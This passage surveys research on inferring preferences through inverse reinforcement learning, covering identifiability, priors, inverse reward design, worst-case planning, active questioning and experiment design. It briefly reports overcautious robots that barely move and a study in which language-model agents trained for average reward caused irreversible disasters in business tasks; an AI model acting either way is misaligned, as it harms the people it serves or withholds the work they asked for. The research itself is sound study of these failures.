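Even if a person could find out about a difference, they may not look closely enough to notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by changing the formula for the log odds of a choice between two options:

log odds = η + β × (difference in utility)

The difference in utility is the one the person would find after careful thought. The multiplier β is zero or positive and measures how strongly this difference affects the choice. The default η is a pull towards one option for some other reason, such as its place at the top of a list. Both β and η can vary between comparisons. Ordinary softmax has β = 1 and η = 0 in every comparison.

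If β and η are unknown, choices no longer determine even the weights on features that vary. Xing proves that any utilities fit any set of choice probabilities, because defaults can be chosen to account for whatever the utilities don't explain. Ruling out defaults only partly solves the problem, because any utilities that rank the more popular option in each pair higher will then fit, with a suitable β for each pair. When two options are equally popular, they may be equally good, or people may have overlooked a large difference between them.

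More choices help the observer tell which option is better only if people pay some attention, meaning β is above zero. When β is low, the information in one choice is proportional to β², so cutting β to a tenth means the observer needs about a hundred times as many choices.

Uneven attention can also mislead an observer who fits an ordinary softmax model. Suppose three flats are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a group of tenants. The tenants choose the best flat over either of the others 60 per cent of the time, but choose the middle flat over the worst 88 per cent of the time, because the worst flat's faults are obvious only beside the middle one. The majority chooses the better flat in every comparison. But if each comparison appears equally often, the fitted model ranks the middle flat first, because its large lead over the worst flat outweighs its narrow loss to the best.

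An observer might also detect the problem by checking whether these percentages fit softmax. Under softmax, the log odds of best over middle and of middle over worst should add up to the log odds of best over worst. Here they add up to 2.4, but the log odds of best over worst are only 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The mismatches made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations with sampling noise alone. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. This is evidence against a single scale of quality for the models, but it isn't specifically evidence of limited attention, because combining votes from different people on different questions can produce the same pattern.

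A consistent default would pass this test. If voters always lean towards familiar formats by the same amount, the log odds still add up, and the fitted model treats the habit as part of what they value. Running water also passes. The observer could not learn its weight even if the tenant were perfectly attentive, because all the tenant's options have it.

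## What a prior can add, and how to act on what it leaves open

Someone choosing between flats B and E for the tenant has to estimate how much running water matters to her, and her choices so far do not show this. A Bayesian observer can take an estimate from a prior. The prior may contain real knowledge about the tenant, but her choices cannot correct it along a silent direction, so any mistake there will remain.

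### Updating along a silent direction

Split the tenant's weights into the part that her choices can reveal, θ (light and rent), and the part along the silent direction, s (running water). The choice probabilities depend only on θ, so P(choices | θ, s) = P(choices | θ). For a fixed θ, Bayes's rule then gives

P(s | θ, choices) = P(choices | θ) × P(s | θ) / P(choices | θ) = P(s | θ)

For any given weights on light and rent, the likelihood cancels in Bayes' rule, so the observer's probabilities for the weight on water stay the same however many choices they observe. Gustafson (2020) states this result for statistical models in general in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*.

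The observer does not know θ exactly, so the posterior for s is the average of P(s | θ) over the posterior for θ. Choices can therefore change the observer's beliefs about water only by changing its beliefs about light and rent. If the prior makes s independent of θ, then P(s | θ) equals P(s), and the posterior for water equals the prior.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums this up by saying there is no "Bayesian free lunch". A prior whose probabilities add up to one always produces a usable posterior, but for some quantities that posterior is the same as the prior. The blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) gives the example of an unknown proportion with a dome-shaped prior that peaks at one half. If the data hold no information about the proportion, the posterior is the same dome, and a plot of it is easy to mistake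 for an estimate learned from the data. The observer cannot avoid this by treating every possible weight on water, from minus infinity to infinity, as equally likely, because the posterior would be just as flat and would have no mean.

### When the prior links two weights

Suppose the observer's prior for the weight on water is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The prior for the weight on light has mean 0 and variance 1, and the weight on rent is independent of both. The observer then learns from the tenant's choices among flats A, B, C and D that her weight on light is 1.

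If water and light are independent in the prior, the weight on water still has mean 0 and variance 4. If the observer believed beforehand that the two weights have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formulas for normal distributions give

new mean = 0 + 0.5 × (2/1) × (1 − 0) = 1

new variance = 4 × (1 − 0.5²) = 3

where 2 and 1 are the standard deviations of the two weights. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its last column gives the probability that the weight on water is above 2, the point at which B becomes better for the tenant than E.

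| Assumed correlation | Mean for water | Variance for water | Probability that B is better than E |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The tenant's choices revealed her weight on light, but the estimated weight on water moved from 0 to 1 because of the assumed correlation of 0.5. All four priors make the same predictions about choices between flats with water, so no number of such choices, by her or by anyone else, can favour one prior over another. With a correlation of 1, the variance would be zero and the observer would claim to know the weight on water exactly. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some models a prior that leaves room for doubt can still identify a parameter in the Bayesian sense when the data alone cannot identify it.

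An observer can also assume a link by accident. Gustafson describes an HIV survey of 787 people in which 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. The data don't show how many of those 36 people were infected. One model allows any share of them to be infected. A second assumes that infected and uninfected people were equally likely to have missing results, which no amount of such data can test. When Gustafson gave the two models equal prior probability, the posterior probability of the second rose to 79 per cent.

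The reason is that the first model's prior happened to favour a missing share of about half, while the second's treated every share as equally likely. Only 4.6 per cent of results were missing, which counted against the first model. The second model's untestable assumption therefore gained support from a better guess about how many results would be missing, not from any evidence about infection.

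Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call P(s | θ) an "unrevisable" prior and propose replacing it with a class of priors and reporting the range of posterior means. If the observer assumes only that the weight on water lies between −5 and 5, this range runs from −5 to 5 however many choices the tenant makes. For light, the range shrinks to the single value 1, so a reader can see that the data determined the weight on light but not the weight on water.

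### Penalties and margins are priors too

Many IRL programs output a single set of weights rather than a distribution. They still need a rule for choosing among weights that fit the choices equally well, and that rule acts as a prior along any direction in which the choices don't constrain the weights.

By Bayes's rule, the log-posterior equals the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, apart from a constant, so a penalty subtracted from the log-likelihood acts like a prior. Subtracting w²/8 for each weight is equivalent to assuming a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4. Subtracting a multiple of |w|, which pushes small weights to exactly zero, is equivalent to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. After 10,000 choices, either penalty barely changes the estimated weight for light. The likelihood is flat for running water, so even the smallest penalty sets that estimate to 0. The program prints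 1.00 for light and 0.00 for water side by side, although only the estimate for light comes from the choices.

The margin rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also picks a value for w₃, the weight on water that the tenant's choices leave open, but it does so in a different way. When she takes A over B, the margin is 2w₁ + 4w₂. Doubling all the weights doubles the margin, so the rule needs a limit on their size. If the limit applies to the sum of the squared weights, a nonzero w₃ leaves less room for w₁ and w₂, so the rule sets w₃ to 0. If each weight only has to lie between −1 and 1, every value of w₃ gives the same margin, and a program that searches the corners of the allowed region returns −1 or 1. Ng and Russell's method also penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, which would bring the answer back to 0. Whether the tenant appears to hate water, love it or not care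 therefore depends on a setting that has nothing to do with her.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that several well-known IRL methods amount to finding the most probable reward function under some prior, which is normal for one margin method and uniform for the others. In one experiment, they drew the true weights on 36 features from a normal distribution centred on zero, and a simulated expert moved around a grid of 576 squares. The weights inferred with a uniform prior differed from the true weights by 4.45 on average (the length of the error vector), compared with 0.83 for those inferred with the correct normal prior. But the policies derived from the two sets of weights lost about the same amount of reward, 0.13 and 0.16, so the correct prior mostly improved the weights in ways that made no difference on that grid.

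Shrinking a weight towards zero makes indifference the default guess, which is often a poor one for a shared feature, since every flat may have the feature precisely because nearly everyone wants it. Preferring the simplest reward function is no more neutral. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that it cannot separate a sensible account from its opposite when the chooser's rationality is unknown.

### Where better priors could come from

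Other people's choices are the obvious source for a prior. If some flats in a neighbouring town lack running water, tenants' choices there reveal their weights on both light and water. The observer can then estimate the mean, variance and correlation instead of assuming them, as in the earlier calculation. The observer must still assume that this tenant resembles the tenants in that town, which would be wrong if people who care a lot about running water had moved away from it.

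The state of the world is another source, which Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* explores with robots in small grids. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that the people there walk around it. Similarly, the pipes in the tenant's building are evidence that somebody once chose to pay for them when a building without pipes was possible. Water was not a shared feature of that person's options, but their choice is direct evidence only about their own preferences.

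Telling the observer something can also help, but only if the information concerns the weight that the choices don't reveal. *Goal completion*, a forum post, considers a program that knows how two features trade off and watches an expert whose behaviour never involves certain other features. The program still cannot work out how the missing features compare.

### Inferring values from other values

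De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, doubts that data on other people can be enough. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band, and researchers have proposed using similar methods to predict what incapacitated patients would want. But many situations people care about are too personal to have close precedents, and new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe have none.

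His own example is a scorpion in his bedroom. He would hate to find one there, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom either. He infers this from what a scorpion would do to things the cousin presumably cares about, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx concludes that observers can infer values from other values, as well as from behaviour.

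The argument assumes that people want many things because they expect them to help bring about other things they want. In another of his examples, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she does not want flu. An ordinary IRL program given this choice as data may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It could not then infer that she wants to avoid flu, because a utility function records how much she values each outcome but not that she values one for the sake of the other.

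His formula for the value of an outcome o, slightly rearranged, is

V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, each x is something that o affects, and the probabilities are what the person believes them to be. If Miriam thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, and flu would cost her 10 units, the vaccine is worth 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

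This can narrow the range of possible values for a preference that choices don't reveal. Suppose the tenant's choices between flats with different commutes show that a free hour each week is worth 0.4 to her. If she would otherwise spend seven hours a week carrying water from a pump, the time saved by running water is worth 2.8 to her. That is above the threshold of 2, so the observer should pick B over E unless she dislikes running water for its own sake by more than 0.8. The observer can infer this because her options varied in free time, though not in running water, and the formula connects the two.

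Like the correlation of 0.5, the connection is an assumption, but it is easier to defend because the observer can check how long it takes to carry water. The term r(o) remains completely open. De Font-Reaulx sets it to zero for the vaccine, which is reasonable, but for music, privacy or the company of friends it may make up most of the value. The method also needs the basic values as inputs. If health is itself a shared feature, the observer cannot use it to work out the value of water.

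The scorpion example is also weaker evidence than it seems. De Font-Reaulx knows nothing in particular about Macron's cousin, so the prediction relies on what he knows about people in general, and it would be wrong about someone who keeps scorpions. The example does support the claim that knowledge of other people's basic values generalizes further than knowledge of their attitudes to scorpions.

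The formula leaves open how to treat preferences that depend on false beliefs. A smoker may value smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. The formula gives the value smoking has for him given that belief, but an assistant still has to decide whether to act on this value or on the one he would have if he knew the facts.

### A reward function as evidence

People can also write down what they want, but Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that an observer should treat even a written reward function as evidence from which to infer what the person wants. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function with maps of grass and dirt in mind. It does not penalise lava, because she never thought of lava. If the robot optimises the function as written, it may drive into lava on a map that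 contains it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function that Alice wrote a proxy. They assume that she is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour she really wants in the training environment, the one she had in mind. Let φ(p) be the feature counts that she would expect from a robot following proxy p in training. If her true weights are w, then

P(Alice writes p | w) = exp(β w·φ(p)) / Z(w)

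where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(q)) over every proxy q she could have written, and a higher β means a better designer. Multiplying by the prior P(w) and rescaling gives the posterior for her true weights.

This is softmax choice again, with proxies as the options. A proxy's features are the amounts of grass, dirt and lava that the robot would cross in training if it followed that proxy, not the numbers Alice wrote down. Training has no lava, so every proxy has a lava count of zero, which makes lava a shared feature.

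Suppose Alice had two proxies to choose from, one that penalises grass and one that does not. In training, the first leads the robot over one square of grass and the second over four. With β = 1, a designer whose true weight on grass is −1 chooses the first proxy with probability 0.95, and a designer who does not mind grass chooses it with probability 0.5. If the two kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, seeing the first proxy raises the probability that Alice dislikes grass from 0.5 to 0.66. Designers who dislike lava and designers who do not care about it are equally likely to choose either proxy, so the robot's probabilities about lava do not change.

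Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every training route does not change the posterior, because the addition cancels just as running water did. For example, if every route crossed five squares of lava, the choices would be as uninformative about lava as if no route crossed any.

By the same reasoning, if Alice had written a penalty of 50 for lava, the model would give it no weight either, because the penalty would not have affected the robot in training. But a real designer who adds a penalty for something that is not on the map probably means it. The model handles omissions correctly, as it was built to, but gives too little weight to explicit warnings.

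Computing Z(w) exactly would require planning a route for every possible proxy. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, which amounts to running ordinary IRL as if the robot had watched β demonstrations with the feature counts φ(p). More trust in Alice means a larger β, and so more of these imagined demonstrations.

### Why expected reward ignores the uncertainty

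The robot now has a posterior in which the weight on lava is as uncertain as it was in the prior. The usual way to act on a posterior is to maximise expected reward. But reward is linear in the weights, so the expected reward of a route is

average of (w·φ) = (average w)·φ

and the robot acts exactly as if it knew that the average weights were correct. If the average weight on lava is 0, it will treat lava as harmless whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 100.

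This is not an error in itself, because if the prior is right, no other plan does better on average. Uncertainty about a weight that choices don't reveal gives the robot a reason for caution only if the prior might be wrong or the robot can learn more before it acts. Both are plausible here, since no evidence has tested the prior for lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use worst-case planning. The robot samples weights from the posterior, scores each route under the sampled weights least favourable to it, and takes the route with the highest score. A route across lava scores very badly under some of the sampled weights, so the robot goes around the lava if it can.

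### Worst compared with what?

Worst-case planning has a complication that planning by expected reward does not. Suppose the observer samples weights on water between −3 and 3 and has to pick B or E for the tenant. With the usual features, E is worth 1.2 and B is worth w₃ − 0.8. The observer could also record the absence of water as a feature of E, which would make E worth 1.2 − w₃ and B worth −0.8. Changing the features this way subtracts w₃ from both utilities, so it doesn't affect choices or inferences.

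| What the observer records | Worst case for E | Worst case for B | Worst-case pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, present in B | 1.2 | −3.8 | E |
| Lack of water, present in E | −1.8 | −0.8 | B |

The pick depends on how the same facts are written down, which is arbitrary. The subtraction cancels when the observer compares two flats at the same weight, but E and B have different worst weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a planner that sets all the features of one action to zero. It will always take that action unless another is better under every weight in the sample.

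Worst-case planning therefore needs a reference point, which determines what the robot does by default when it is unsure. The paper tests three reference points. Setting the value of the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is. Setting the value of the average feature counts from training to zero makes it try to repeat what it would have done in training. The third option compares each route with all the other routes on the map. The training average worked best, which the paper suggests is probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more reliable than taking it over a whole route. With the per-step method, a single sampled set of weights does not have to be pessimistic about every terrain at once.

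Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a different measure that avoids the problem when the task is planning. They compare each policy with the best policy for the same reward function and minimise the largest possible loss. The largest loss from picking E is 1, which occurs when the weight on water is 3. The largest loss from picking B is 5, which occurs when the weight is −3. Both ways of recording water give the same losses, so the observer picks E either way.

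The safer pick still depends on the range of weights the observer allows. If weights could go up to 8, picking E could lose 6, and B would be safer. Observing more of the tenant's choices would not show which range is right. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a working paper in econometrics, considers only priors close to a benchmark and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result across them. Someone must still choose the benchmark and decide how close to it the priors must be.

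Lazzati and Metelli's approach also bounds the observer's error. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, cares about a ball, a square and a triangle that lie on a three-lane road, and the program has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback from her are compatible with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so they do not show which policy she prefers. The program's estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by about 1.64.

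### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps with target, dirt, grass and lava squares. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. In four conditions, they counted how often robots entered lava, comparing one that took the proxy literally with others that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning.

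In the first, the robot could recognise all four kinds of terrain, and only the weight on lava was unknown. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. As with the view and the stairs, training could reveal only the sum of the weights on the two sensors. The literal robot sometimes went to the false targets, while the cautious one preferred squares that both sensors identified as the target.

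The other two conditions were more realistic, because the robot had no lava detector. It saw each square as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition they fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains. In the other they trained a classifier to label each square as target, dirt or grass, and assigned the rewards to those labels.

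The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one when they could recognise the terrain, and the results with raw numbers were similar. Many sets of weights matched on the three safe terrains but differed on lava, so worst-case planning kept the robot away from squares unlike any in training. All the robots did much worse with the classifier, which had to label each lava square as a familiar terrain and had a good chance of labelling at least one as a target. These labels left out the information that could have warned the robot.

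The method also needs features that can express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot's only features for each terrain were its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would come close to what Alice wants.

### Lava and gold

Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the person would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Tests in Lavaland could not show this drawback, because the only unfamiliar terrain there was deadly. The literal robot would have looked better on maps where the new terrain was always treasure.

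A fairer test would make unfamiliar squares sometimes good and sometimes bad. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using 100 random grids of 64 squares. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution, which they also gave the programs as a prior. Each program received five demonstrations of five steps, covering at most 25 squares, and then planned to maximize either its average return over the posterior or its average return in the worst tenth of cases. They computed the posterior both with ValueWalk, which is slow and nearly exact, and with QVIRL, their own faster approximation. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward.

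| Posterior | Program plans for | True return | Return in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Worst tenth | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst tenth | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Caution made little difference. With ValueWalk, it lost no points and gained about two in the bad cases, which is less than the standard error of either figure. With QVIRL, it lost about four points and gained less than one. Caution had little to protect against, because the prior was correct by construction and the grids contained no equivalent of lava, meaning a rare square far worse than the prior would suggest. The best policy for the true reward scored only −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases, because it crossed many squares whose reward the demonstrations had not determined. A planner with the same evidence as the programs would have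 needed luck to choose that policy.

In a smaller example from the same paper, the program is given the reward of every square on a grid except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A single demonstration does not show whether a shortcut through that square is worth taking. If the program uses average reward, it values the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. If it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of the shortcut falls to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

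Risk-averse training can make a larger difference when disasters happen. *TAP* (2026) studies language-model agents that carry out business tasks. The danger there is a hidden fact about the situation, not an unknown weight. Across 1,295 tasks, such a fact meant that doing the job the direct way would cause an irreversible disaster in 12.4 per cent of episodes on average. Training for the highest average reward made the agents less safe, and a larger penalty for harm did not fix this. Training that gave more weight to bad outcomes reduced harm below the level of the untrained model and largely preserved the agents' ability to finish their tasks. But these agents could learn caution because the disasters lowered their reward in training, and a silent weight produces no such signal.

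### Asking before acting

For the pot of gold, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot ask. Caution then keeps it out of trouble until it gets an answer. Even when lava and gold look the same, the robot has good reason to weigh the two possibilities differently, because it can usually come back for gold it passed up but can't recover from entering lava.

The observer can calculate the value of asking from the prior. Under the independent prior for water, with mean 0 and variance 4, the observer would pick E, which is the wrong flat if the weight is above 2. The expected loss from picking E is 0.17 units, or about €56 a month at the tenant's weight on rent. A truthful answer would save that much on average, so a phone call is worth making. Under the prior with a correlation of 0.5, the expected saving rises to 0.30 units, or about €100 a month. The observer's willingness to ask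 therefore also depends on the prior, and an observer who is wrongly certain that tenants do not care about water will never call.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested a program that combined cautious planning with asking questions, on grids of 144 squares. The program repeatedly showed a simulated person several reward functions and asked which one led to the best behaviour on a given map. Between questions it planned cautiously, either by taking the worst case over 10 or 100 sampled reward functions or by subtracting the variance of the reward from its average. Subtracting the unscaled variance gave the best results, and multiplying the variance by 100 before subtracting it gave worse ones.

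While the reward function was still very uncertain, the cautious program's routes were more predictable than those of a program that maximised expected reward, but they earned much less. Some robots hardly left the starting square. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", and notes that with a large enough penalty on variance a robot might even choose a harmful action because its reward is certain. The cautious program stopped earning less once the answers had left little uncertainty about the reward function, which was also about when the expected-reward program began to act optimally.

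In another run, Liampas added new features with each batch of maps, so the program regularly encountered features it had no evidence about. Early on, caution cut the variance of its reward almost in half. After about 40 updates, both the cautious program and the one that maximized expected reward acted optimally. The simulated person knew the true reward and could judge any reward function by the route it produced, which most people could not do.

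The maps mattered as much as the number of questions. An earlier method used questions about only one training map. It came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never recovered the whole reward function, because one map often lacked the situations needed to distinguish all the features. When Liampas spread the questions over several maps, the program recovered the reward function exactly after 10 to 30 updates.

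## Changing the options to expose a hidden preference

Liampas's program learned more once its questions covered several maps. An observer can also gain evidence without asking questions, by changing the agent's options.

Offering flat E, which has no running water, can quickly reveal how much a tenant values water. Given a choice between E and flat B, a softmax tenant picks E with probability 0.88 if her weight on water is 0, and 0.05 if it is 5. If these are the only two possible weights, an observer who infers the weight from the majority of three choices will be right 96 per cent of the time when it is 0 and over 99 per cent when it is 5.

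Telling a weight of 5 from a weight of 6 takes longer, because the tenant turns E down nearly every time in both cases. The observer can speed this up by raising B's rent from €600 to €1,600. The tenant then takes E 50 per cent of the time if her weight is 5 and 27 per cent if it is 6. A choice is most informative about the weight on water when the tenant is close to indifferent, so a good experimenter keeps adjusting the offer towards that point.

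### What a new option has to add

Each new pair of options adds a row d to the matrix M of feature differences. A silent direction v remains silent only if d·v = 0. If every silent direction remains silent, the new pair reveals nothing beyond what unlimited choices from the old pairs would reveal. Otherwise, the number of independent silent directions falls by exactly one. For example, the row for E minus B, (2, 0, −1), removes the silent direction (0, 0, 1), which makes the weight on water identifiable.

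New options reveal the tenant's preference for water only if some of the available flats have water and others don't. If the observer takes the tenant to a building where no flat has water, all the options share the same value again, now 0 instead of 1. A new option can also differ from the others in more than one previously shared feature. Suppose that E has no heating either, while every other flat has it. The row becomes (2, 0, −1, −1), and the observer learns only the sum of the weights on water and heating. To separate the two weights, the observer needs another flat that has water or heating but not both.

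### Searching with complete control

Amin and Singh work out how many experiments an observer would need if it could set the transition probabilities freely and see what the agent does in every state. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on its state. Their method needs only two actions.

The first stage finds the best and worst states.

1. Put the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state.
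2. See what the agent does. If it stays in s instead of moving to s′, then s is at least as rewarding as s′, whatever the discount factor.
3. Keep the better state of each pair, form new pairs and repeat until one state is left. A second search that keeps the worse states finds the worst one.

The pairs do not affect each other, so one environment can test them all at once. Each experiment therefore halves the number of candidates. With 100 states, finding the best state takes seven experiments, and finding the worst takes seven more.

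The second stage places every other state on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

1. Make the best and worst states inescapable.
2. In each remaining state, let one action keep the agent there. Let the other send it to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p.
3. If the agent gambles, its current state is worth at most p. If it stays, the state is worth at least p. Move p to the middle of the range that is left and repeat.

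Suppose a state is worth one third. The agent accepts a gamble with p = 0.5, refuses one with p = 0.25 and accepts one with p = 0.375, so the value lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each state can have its own p, so the observer can search for all the values in parallel. After six rounds, the observer knows every value to within 0.01, which brings the total to 20 experiments. With 10,000 states, the total would be 34. In general, the number of experiments is O(log(d/ε)), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error the observer will accept.

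The speed depends on the agent never making a mistake and knowing the odds of every gamble. One mistake in the first stage could permanently eliminate the best state. If the agent chose by softmax, the observer would have to repeat each test until it was clear which option the agent chose more often.

### Choosing among the environments available

Most observers cannot change the environment this freely. For an observer who must choose from a limited list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. The observer starts with all the reward functions that fit the behaviour seen so far. For each environment on the list, the observer works out the smallest part of this set that the agent's behaviour there could rule out. The observer then runs the experiment in the environment where this minimum is largest, and repeats the process.

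The greedy rule considers only the next experiment, but this does little harm, because an experiment never rules out more reward functions after other experiments than it would have before them. Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume of reward functions in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within δ of that volume in n ln(V/δ) experiments, where V is the initial volume of the whole set. If δ is 1 per cent of V, that is about 4.6n experiments.

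They tested the rule on simulated agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the observer could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The observer saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. Two simpler methods drew mazes at random. The table gives the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Method | Mazes observed | Largest error |
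|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

The figure for a single maze is the best that Amin and Singh found after trying 100 mazes with a range of settings, and it is still very poor. A program that guessed 5 for every square would have had an error of exactly 5. With random mazes, the error after 25 rounds was about as large as the smaller rewards, so the estimates could not reliably show which squares had them, while the greedy rule's estimates could. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes could provide no more information. Choosing experiments well therefore does more than speed up learning. Developers face a similar choice when they select which pairs of responses people compare to train a language model.

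### When two environments are enough

An observer can learn more per environment from a softmax agent, whose choice probabilities give equations instead of inequalities. In one environment, any set of state values v fits the behaviour. If the same reward guides the agent in two environments, the reward formula must give the same answer in both:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected v₁ of the next state) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected v₂ of the next state)

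There is one such equation for every action in every state, and two unknown values for every state. The town with ten junctions and three turnings at each therefore has 30 equations for 20 unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice in a task that never ends, so one degree of freedom always remains. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that if no other degree of freedom remains, two environments determine the reward up to that constant. The equations may also contradict one another, in which case no single reward explains both sets of behaviour.

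Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that an observer can run before collecting any behaviour. For each action a, the observer writes the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the action's transition tables in the two environments. The observer then stacks these blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stacked matrix is one less than twice the number of states, which is 19 for the town. This is the sequential counterpart of the rank condition for flats.

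The two environments may differ only in the discount factor, γ. For example, Ben dislikes walking to the woods but enjoys the path from there to his home. Let x be how much more he likes setting off for the woods than for the market, and let y be how much more he likes the path home from the woods than the one from the market. His log odds of choosing the woods are x + γy. With γ = 0.9 he chooses the woods 71 per cent of the time, which gives x + 0.9y = 0.9. With γ = 0.5 he chooses them 4 per cent of the time, which gives x + 0.5y = −3.1. Solving the two equations gives x = −8.1 and y = 10.

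The observer can now tell Ben from Ada and Cleo, but still cannot tell how much he enjoys either path home, because adding the same amount to both changes neither equation. The observer can identify the whole reward from two discount factors only if the environment meets a further condition. When transitions are deterministic, the condition is that all the states are linked. The same condition determines whether a single environment is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. Ben's map does not meet it because home is not linked to the woods or the market.

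Simulations agree with the theory. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* used an environment with ten states, five actions and random transitions. Rewards fitted to behaviour at a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that behaviour almost perfectly but did not match the true rewards. Adding behaviour at a discount factor of 0.25 consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states each, and every pair passed the rank test. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough to reduce the agent's slips to a neighbouring square from 40 to 20 per cent of moves.

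The test's guarantee holds only for perfect data. If the two environments are nearly the same, a small error in the estimated choice probabilities can cause a large error in the reward. The transition tables are usually estimates too, and their errors can make a matrix seem to have full rank when it does not. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test that requires a margin that grows with the error in the tables.

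Finding two discount factors to compare may also be hard, because two people with different amounts of patience may not want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent adapt as its environment changes, for example a driver before and after a bridge closes. The observer then only has to assume that the driver still wants the same things.

### Variables that nobody controls

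Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. They prove that if part of the state is exogenous in every environment, the reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of experts.

Suppose, for example, that it rains on 30 per cent of days, independently of the day before, and a walker loses c on each rainy day. With a discount factor of 0.9, her expected total discounted loss is 0.3c/(1 − 0.9) = 3c. In a town where it rains on 60 per cent of days, the loss is 6c. The loss differs between the towns, as distance from the sea did between the port and the inland town, but within each town it is the same under every policy. Observing her choices within more towns with different climates would therefore reveal nothing about c.

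Rain can still affect her choices if it makes the woods muddy, and an observer can learn how much more she dislikes wet woods than a wet market. But the observer can't infer her dislike of rain itself until her choices affect how much rain she gets. If she could choose which of the two towns to live in, her choice would be evidence about c, because rain would lower her reward by 3c more in the wetter one.

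An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to know c. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where wind pushed them an extra step. They found that observing agents in four environments with different winds revealed as much about the reward as observing more agents would. The inferred reward was wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new wind pattern. They prove that an inferred reward produces optimal behaviour in a new environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further.

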